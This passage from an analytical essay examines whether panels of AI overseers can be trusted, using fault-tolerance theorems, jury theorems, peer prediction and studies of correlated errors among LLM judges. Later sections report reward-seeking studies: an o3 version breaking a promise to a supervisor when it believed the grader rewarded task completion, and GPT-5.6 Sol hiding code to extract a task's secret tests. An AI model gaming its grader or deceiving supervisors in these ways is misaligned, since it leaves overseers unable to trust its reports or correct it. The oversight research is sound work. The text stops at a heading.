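A rule can recover the correct state from a bad start if it is biased towards that state. Suppose a gate that outputs 0 whenever at least one of its three inputs is 0 replaces the majority gate. If 0 is correct, each input is wrong with probability a, and the gate fails with probability e, then the output is wrong with probability e + (1 − 2e)a³. With a 1% failure rate and 99% of inputs wrong at the start, the error rate falls over six layers to 96%, 88%, 68%, 31%, 4% and finally 1%.

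But if the correct answer is 1, the same six layers raise the error rate from 1% to 99%. The gate contains no information about the question, so whoever chose it had to know already that the answer was 0, and that choice is the anchor.

Even a rule that favours one state may not bring the system to that state. Gács describes a model from the 1960s, first simulated by O. N. Stavskaya, in which each site on a line is healthy or sick. At each step, a site becomes or stays sick if it or its right-hand neighbour was sick, unless it heals spontaneously; otherwise it stays healthy. The rule favours health, since a healthy line stays healthy for ever. If healing is frequent enough, the line becomes healthy from any start, but if healing is too rare, a line that starts entirely sick never fully recovers.

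Code review often uses an asymmetric rule in which one objection is enough to block a change. This protects against bad changes when most reviewers are careless, but it also blocks good changes when one reviewer is mistaken. The people who set the policy have judged that a bad change does more harm than a delay, and that judgement comes from outside the vote.

### Which parts of the argument apply to AI overseers

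The weakest step in applying this argument to AI overseers is treating truth and falsehood as interchangeable. Swapping 0s and 1s makes no difference to Toom's rule, but mistakes can leave signs. A broken program may crash, a false claim may contradict other claims, and an invalid proof fails when a computer checks it. Overseers that look for such signs can move towards the truth even if most of them start out wrong.

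Extra information can sometimes expose a hidden error. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) gives the example of computers connected in a line or a ring, where each can detect only its immediate neighbours. A computer in the middle of a line has two neighbours, and so does every computer in a ring, so these computers can't detect which arrangement they are in. Suppose each computer is also given a label stating its distance from one end of the line, and checks that its label fits its neighbours' labels. In a ring, no set of labels passes, because the computer with the smallest label would have to be at an end or have a neighbour with a smaller label, and neither is possible. The labels can come from an untrusted source because false ones always fail somewhere. Overseers could likewise ask an AI for evidence that is hard to fake, if such evidence exists for the question.

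A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Fatès and colleagues give an example with three colours in which only two adjacent cells clash, yet removing the clash properly requires changing cells arbitrarily far away. They found rules that stabilize colourings of a two-dimensional grid with two colours and with four or more, but none for three. Repair is easy when there is a "safe" symbol that may stand next to anything, because a rule can write it over every clash. For an overseer, the equivalent might be to withdraw any disputed claim, which would restore consistency but could remove true claims along with false ones.

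Many errors cause no contradiction. If every reviewer believes that an unsafe command is safe, their verdicts agree and the code passes their tests, unless a test happens to use the command in a dangerous way. The overseers cannot distinguish the true state from the false one for errors like this, so the symmetry argument applies in full.

Overseers also start with many correct beliefs from training, which voting can reinforce. The symmetry argument gives no reason to expect them to start out wrong, but it applies separately to each kind of question. Suppose that reviewers vote in layers like von Neumann's gates, with independent errors, and that 90% are right about memory leaks while 90% are wrong about one rare command. Voting would raise both figures to about 99%.

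## Whether agreement among overseers shows they are right

Reviewers who vote in layers can reach 99% agreement on a correct verdict about memory leaks and on a mistaken one about a rare command. Someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell from the level of agreement which one was right. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied how strongly agreement suggests that a judgment is correct when nobody has the right answers to check it against.

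### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet made two assumptions:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether any other voter is right.
- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.

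The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. By the law of large numbers, as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, each voter's chance of being right. In a large group, the majority is therefore almost certainly right if p is 0.6, but almost certainly wrong if p is 0.4. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and only 2% of the time with 101.

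Independence is also hard to achieve. Kai Spiekermann and Franz Dietrich point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same evidence or learnt the same concepts. We can restore independence by looking only at cases where those shared influences are the same, such as trials in which a key witness lies convincingly. But in trials like these most voters are probably wrong, so the competence assumption fails. Spiekermann and Dietrich call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

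They also describe a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions, in which the evidence may sometimes mislead everyone as long as it helps more often than it misleads. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. For example, suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 20% of the time on the tenth, where the evidence misleads them all. A single reviewer is then right 74% of the time, and a very large panel 90% of the time. The panel splits about 80 to 20 on every question, so the size of the majority doesn't show which questions it got wrong.

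### Estimating accuracy without the answers

To use Condorcet's theorem, someone has to know that p is above 1/2. They can check this by comparing the votes with the correct answers, but they can also learn a surprising amount without the answers.

Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) describes how people usually apply it. They start by guessing that the majority is right on every question, and use those guesses to estimate each judge's error rates. They then give the more accurate judges more weight, guess the answers again, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round's estimates fit the votes at least as well as the previous round's, but a bad first guess can lead to a bad final answer.

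Researchers now use this method as a baseline for newer ways of combining AI judges' ratings. *AGORA* (2026) shows one of the method's weaknesses. On a five-point scale, the method needs 20 probabilities for each judge to describe how often the judge gives each rating to items at each true quality level. If quality varies continuously rather than in five steps, some error remains however many items the judges rate.

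Parisi and colleagues found a more direct approach, based on how often the judges agree. Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The judges' errors are independent, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Judge A is right 80% of the time, B 70% and C 90%. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree with probability

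0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

In the same way, A and C agree with probability 0.74, and B and C with probability 0.66.

Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can work backwards. For a judge who is right with probability p, let d = 2p − 1, which is twice the judge's distance from chance. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who flips a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. For any two judges,

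2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = d₁ × d₂.

The three agreement rates therefore give

d_A × d_B = 0.24, d_A × d_C = 0.48 and d_B × d_C = 0.32.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives d_A² = 0.36, so d_A is either 0.6 or −0.6, which means judge A is right either 80% or 20% of the time. The same steps give 70% or 30% for B, and 90% or 10% for C. All three products are positive, so the three values of d have the same sign. The accuracies of A, B and C are therefore either 80%, 70% and 90%, or 20%, 30% and 10%.

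Reversing every correct answer while keeping every vote the same would make each judge wrong exactly as often as they used to be right. Because yes and no are equally often correct, any given pattern of votes is just as likely in the reversed situation as in the original, so collecting more votes doesn't help to tell the two apart.

Parisi and colleagues proved a more general formula, which also covers unbalanced questions and judges who are better at one answer than the other. It has the same sign ambiguity, which they resolve by assuming that most judges do better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, make the same assumption and note that the problem can't be solved without this or a similar one. The assumption is the anchor here, a single bit of information that can't be inferred from the votes.

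Knowing how often the correct answer is yes can also show whether overseers are mostly right or mostly wrong. Jaffe and colleagues mention epidemiology, where researchers may already know how common a disease is. Suppose that 90% of the code changes submitted for review are safe. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will approve 74% of changes, and one who is right 20% of the time will approve 26%, so the approval rate distinguishes them. But the 90% figure has to come from a source other than these reviewers.

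The assumption that most judges beat chance also has to hold for each kind of question. If someone used the method only on questions about the rare command, which each reviewer gets wrong 90% of the time, it would estimate their accuracy at 90%. Mixing in other questions would instead break the independence assumption, because the reviewers are all likely to be wrong whenever that command appears.

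A small conspiracy is easier to detect than a shared mistake. Parisi and colleagues considered a cartel of judges who all try to report the same false answers. The agreement rates then no longer fit a single set of values for d, which reveals two groups. But the equations treat both groups as noisy reporters of their own preferred answers, so the method favours the truth only if the cartel is small enough.

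### What disagreement can rule out

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, observes that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, while two who agree on every question could have any score from 0% to 100%.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build an alarm that works without knowing the correct answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The humans preferred the second answer 10 times and GPT-4 preferred it 18 times. We can tell from these totals alone that they disagreed about at least eight pairs, so at least one of them was wrong about four or more. That is enough to raise the alarm if the user requires every judge to be right at least 90% of the time.

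The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it can greatly understate the problem. GPT-4 was right about only 14% of the ties, measured against the votes of human experts. If the two judges' totals had matched, the alarm would not have gone off.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that on two subjective criteria, AI judges agreed with one another about as much as human raters did, but their agreement with humans was only 58–66% as strong. This is a reason to doubt the common practice of treating agreement between AI judges as a sign of quality.

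### Peer prediction

These methods take the judges' behaviour as given. Economists have instead looked for rewards that encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, in which people earn more if their reports help to predict other people's reports. A related scheme, published by Drazen Prelec in 2004, also asks people how they expect others to answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

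Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version of peer prediction on language models. A separate model estimates the probability of B's report before and after seeing A's report. A's score is

log P(B's report, given A's report) − log P(B's report).

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, answer balanced yes/no questions with independent errors, and each is right 90% of the time. If both are honest, their reports match 82% of the time. With base-2 logarithms, A gains 0.71 points for each match and loses 1.47 for each mismatch, for an average of 0.32 points per question. If A always answers yes while B remains honest, A's average falls to −0.38. If A reverses every report, it falls to −1.08. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone.

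Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. If everyone always answers yes, every report is predictable in advance and everyone scores 0. A lone honest reviewer would also score 0, so nobody has a reason to change. Everyone scores less this way than they would if all were honest. But if everyone reverses every report, the reports match 82% of the time, just as honest ones do, and everyone again averages 0.32 points. Rewards based only on how the reports relate to one another are therefore the same for honesty and consistent reversal.

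Qiu and colleagues present a theorem that, if all participants share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Other equilibria could still give an equal reward. Honesty here means reporting what one believes, and that belief may be false. If every reviewer believes that an unsafe command is safe, peer prediction gives none of them a reason to report otherwise.

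In the experiments, peer prediction was quite good at discouraging lies. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The method used a model with only 135 million parameters to make the predictions, and it worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to grade the answers directly.

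The method was less reliable when more participants lied. In one test with four participants, honest answers scored better than deceptive ones when one participant lied, but worse when two or three did. When a much smaller model made the predictions, honest answers scored better with two liars, and the results with three were mixed.

The scores could even be lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. Correct answers tended to score slightly higher when a model with 500 million parameters made the predictions (a correlation of 0.19), but lower when a model with 7 billion parameters made them (−0.16). Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but fell with accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several models on a small set of questions with known answers and using whichever predicts best, which is sensible but relies on the known answers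 as an anchor.

### Coherentism and agreeing witnesses

Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask what justifies a belief, because every reason seems to need another reason. Coherentists reply that a whole system of beliefs can be justified without a foundation because its parts support one another. Similarly, overseers who check one another might need no final overseer.

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2025), describes two standard objections to such theories. The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly without having anything to do with the outside world. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. The three judges illustrate the second objection, since two opposite sets of correct answers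 fit their votes equally well.

Much of the modern debate is about witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because false witnesses would be unlikely to invent the same one. But Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that agreement between independent witnesses could be enough without any initial credibility.

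Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that Lewis was right, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Olsson's proof assumes that the witnesses are independent, both when the story is true and when it is false, and that one report alone leaves the story's probability unchanged. The second assumption means that each witness is equally likely to tell the story whether it is true or false. Because the witnesses are independent, the chance that both tell it is also the same in either case, so their agreement leaves the probability unchanged too.

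Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. If witnesses choose names at random, each names Smith 10% of the time, whether or not Smith is guilty. When two witnesses name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 10%.

A little credibility makes a large difference. Suppose each witness names the real criminal 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises to 20%. With two witnesses it is 36%, and with five it is 86%. But if each witness names the real criminal only 5% of the time, which is worse than chance, then two witnesses who agree on Smith lower the probability to about 2%.

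Huemer later rejected the 1997 argument. In 2011 he proposed two weaker conditions: the first witness's report leaves the story's probability unchanged if the second witness doesn't confirm it, and, once the first witness has told the story, the second is more likely to tell it if it is true. Under these conditions, agreement raises the probability, but so does the first report alone. After that report, the probability is an average of a higher value, which applies if the second witness confirms the story, and the original value, which applies otherwise. The average is higher than the original value, so Huemer's witnesses have some credibility of their own, which is what Lewis required.

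BonJour's claim is easier to defend if the witnesses share an unknown level of reliability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses always name the criminal, and a 90% chance that both always name an innocent person, each choosing at random. One report naming Smith leaves the probability that Smith is guilty at 10%, but two raise it to 50%, because liars who choose separately rarely choose the same name. Reaching this result requires knowing how the liars choose names. If they agree on a name beforehand, two reports leave the probability at 10%.

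A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two overseers who are both wrong always agree. If two overseers independently arrive at the same long number, their agreement is much better evidence that they are right, unless something has led both to the same wrong number.

Some coherentists reject the use of probability here. Ted Poston argues that Olsson's result doesn't apply to theories like Paul Thagard's, which judge beliefs by how well they explain one another. But Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so it also relies on something other than coherence.

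### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues turn this problem into a general limit on monitoring. If two runs can leave the same record although only one kept to its goal, a monitor that judges only by that record can't certify the system completely, which would mean approving every run that kept to its goal and rejecting every run that did not. The proof holds however intelligent the monitor is, and it also applies to a person who reads only the logs.

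The proof is short, so the main question is whether its premises are true of a particular system. Li and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to update a service but can reach it only through an alias, a name that stands for some other address. The alias might lead to the right service or the wrong one, and if the responses look the same in both cases, the records do too. If the agent can also obtain an authenticated identity for the service, the two records differ and the argument no longer applies. In general, extra information is enough if runs with the same record and the same extra information are either all correct or all incorrect.

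An AI overseer can sometimes get such information itself, for instance by searching the literature for a doubtful reference, so the limit comes from what the overseer can observe rather than from its being an AI.

Complete certification is also a strict standard, because it allows no mistakes. Li and colleagues accept that monitors can be useful without meeting it. If 95% of the runs that leave a given record are correct, a monitor can approve them all and be wrong only 5% of the time.

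High accuracy can be misleading, though. Li and colleagues cite an audit finding that, in early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. A monitor that approved every paper would be right about 99.6% of the time but would miss every fake citation. Learning how many papers have fake citations also requires a search outside the papers.

Statistical monitoring can't show which explanation is right for the three judges, because any given pattern of votes is equally likely under both. If the two explanations start out equally probable, they will still be equally probable after a million votes.

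Statistical monitoring is more useful for noticing change. A monitor can learn what a system's records normally look like and raise an alarm when they begin to differ. This can help keep a reliable system reliable, but only if someone has already established that its normal behaviour is correct.

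## Shared, systematic and targeted errors

Toom's theorem applies only when faults are rare and scattered enough that any k given points all fail with probability at most eᵏ, for some small e. AI overseers can violate this condition if their errors share a cause, if they all get some kinds of question wrong, or if the model they judge has learnt what they miss.

### Errors with a common cause

Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and by Condorcet's theorem this error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

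Now suppose that half of each judge's error has a common cause, such as a false statement in all their training data. In 5% of cases, the common cause misleads every judge. In the other 95%, each judge errs independently with probability 0.053, which keeps each one's overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² − 2 × 0.053³) ≈ 0.058.

The panel is wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate for independent judges. Adding judges can lower this by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a panel of any size is wrong at least 5% of the time.

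Toom's condition fails here for every small e. The chance that ten judges are all wrong is at least 5%, and e¹⁰ reaches 5% only if e is about 0.74 or more. With more judges, the required e approaches 1.

Researchers usually measure this dependence as the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same questions. In the example it is 0.47. A formula from survey statistics converts an average correlation of ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent votes:

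n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of ρ = 0.47, even a thousand judges count as only about two. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But that doesn't explain as easily why models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, or why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

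Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each with similarly accurate models from other developers. They also had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judging models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

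Shared errors reduce the benefit of using a panel of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

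Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges still counted as only two independent judges on a test of choosing the better of two answers, where the right choice was clearer. People make correlated errors too, although Kohli estimates that ten human raters would count as four to six independent ones.

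Most of those judges were models from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

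### Questions that defeat every judge

Judges can also fail together without any common cause, because some questions are too hard for all of them. Suppose the judges err independently on any given question, and each is wrong 2.2% of the time on 90% of questions and 80% of the time on the other 10%, for an average error rate of 10%.

With three judges, the majority is wrong on 0.14% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. With an unlimited number of judges, it is always right on the easy questions and always wrong on the hard ones. The average error therefore falls from 10% with one judge to 9.1% with three, then rises back towards 10% as more are added.

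Average accuracy is the same for a panel with unlimited votes as for a single judge, so it does not show that accuracy on the hard questions has fallen from one in five to zero.

A commenter raised this problem against reliability amplification, a proposal to combine several runs of a mostly reliable agent into an agent that fails less often. The commenter wrote that the scheme assumes the agent is unlikely to fail on any given input, and that it makes matters worse on questions where the agent is likely to fail. They concluded that such questions need a separate remedy, and that reliability amplification is meant for failures that don't depend on the question.

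In practice, it is hard to tell whether judges share errors because the questions are hard or because the errors have a common cause. The judges in this example err independently on each question, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.61 across all questions because the same questions are hard for all of them. Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item, and found that this accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. That is some evidence for a common cause, but human disagreement measures how hard an item is for people, and every model could still fail on a question that people find easy.

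A majority vote can be wrong even when some models in the group have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can fall short of the best possible rule when judges share hidden influences, but a better rule is hard to find in practice. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and on the main test Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority.

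### What different models add

The most common reply is to use different models, which works better than asking the same one repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94–0.97 within juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66–0.71 for one MiniMax model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates, and found an error correlation of 0.91 between estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Even a correlation of 0.59 limits any number of models to 1.7 effective votes.

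Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

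The arithmetic explains why the benefit is so small. If two judges each accept a proportion p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If each member of a pair has an error rate p of 10%, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering p to 7% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces them to 2.8%. A more diverse pair can therefore make more joint mistakes than a more accurate one.

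Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, even though its errors were much less independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, so it isn't clear in advance which kind of panel to choose.

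How independent models are also depends on the task. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between them in forecasting, and an average of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks. Someone who wants independent overseers has to measure the overseers' errors on the kind of question they will face, which again requires known answers.

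Diversity works best when judges have to produce their own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different families solve problems independently, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions by a Qwen model. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this selected a correct solution 17 times, the most possible with those candidates. Taking the most common answer among repeated attempts by one model succeeded 11 times, and having a single model score the candidates succeeded 9 times.

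Thirty problems is a small test, but Liu also measured how often every model in the panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, where wrong answers can be almost any number. It happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### What different information adds

Overseers might also make different mistakes if they saw different information. There is little direct evidence about this, but Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar idea. They asked models whether claims were true, and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a claim's truth from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text.

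Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of ordinary answers. The improvement came entirely from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as the answers' errors (0.25). But all the probes judged the same claims. An overseer that runs a program and one that searches for known flaws might differ much more, and this experiment doesn't test that.

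The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges both accept the same pair, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining cases, both judges accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and the check could not detect the error.

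### Training against an overseer's mistakes

Unlike random noise, the errors of a model trained on an overseer's verdicts are related to what the overseer fails to notice, because only the mistakes that pass review earn a reward.

Suppose an overseer approves every sound answer and rejects every bad one, except for one kind of bad answer that it always approves. On an easy task, a model gives sound answers 60% of the time, bad answers that the overseer rejects 38%, and bad answers that it approves 2%. If the developers then train the model only on approved answers, about 3% of its training examples are bad.

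On a harder task, only 1% of the same model's answers might be sound, while 97% are bad and caught by the overseer, and 2% are bad but approved. Two thirds of the approved answers are then bad, even though the overseer caught 98% of the bad answers it saw. After training on the approved answers, the model will make this kind of mistake more often, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if developers train AI systems to produce safety research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

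A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking.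 The documents gave the other party the opposite preference because a model that learnt only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

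They then tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The balance changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

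In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When the documents instead had the grader rewarding honesty and the leadership wanting the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

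Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86.

These experiments show that models can come to depend heavily on what they believe a grader rewards, at least in coding tasks. The researchers supplied those beliefs, so the experiments don't show a model discovering an overseer's blind spots. But Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

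A second overseer whose verdicts played no part in the training might catch what the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident but wrong according to the answer key. A panel of three higher-tier language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. The answer key itself may be wrong in some of these cases, but the result suggests that a second AI judge may miss many of the first one's errors.

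### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents can also fail together because each one leaves the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

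With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the others. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

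The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to find that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference was 4 points after allowing for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less in the news task. The researchers told the model reading the transcripts how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

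None of the extra review the researchers tried consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They gave each coder a reviewer, had coders review one another, and had the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole.

Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better, raising the team's score by 26 points in the sepsis task. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone to follow, the gain was 32 points. The specification alone added 15 points without making agents test more or find more problems, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious. The two together were also the most reliable option in the news task, although with Opus 4.6, teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

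Assigning a safety role in this way restores the care one agent would have taken on its own, but it doesn't add independent judgement, because the safety lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team.

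## Whether overseer error rates stay below the threshold as tasks get harder

Under Toom's theorem, a large fault-tolerant system doesn't need more reliable parts than a small one. An error rate per cell that is low enough for a hundred cells is also low enough for a billion. But the theorem assumes that the rate doesn't rise as the system grows. That assumption is doubtful for AI overseers, because people add layers of oversight mainly to take on harder tasks, where overseers tend to make more mistakes.

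### When errors rise with difficulty

Suppose an overseer is wrong 2% of the time on easy tasks, and its error rate doubles with each level of difficulty. The rate reaches 16% after three doublings and 32% after the fourth, which takes it past the majority gate's threshold of 1/6. If such overseers vote in layers like von Neumann's gates, with independent errors and a mostly correct first layer, the error rate eventually settles as follows:

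| Each overseer's own error rate | Error rate after many layers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 4% | 4.6% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 37.9% |
| 32% | 50% |

Verdicts become unreliable before the error rate reaches the threshold. At an error rate of 16%, the overseers still preserve some information about the right answer, but their final verdict is wrong more than a third of the time. At 32%, it is no better than chance.

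Better overseers only postpone this. An error rate that starts at 0.1%, twenty times lower, passes 1/6 at the eighth doubling instead of the fourth.

The doubling is only an assumption. If the error rate rose with difficulty but levelled off at 5%, voting would work at every level.

### Noise that grows with a quantum computer

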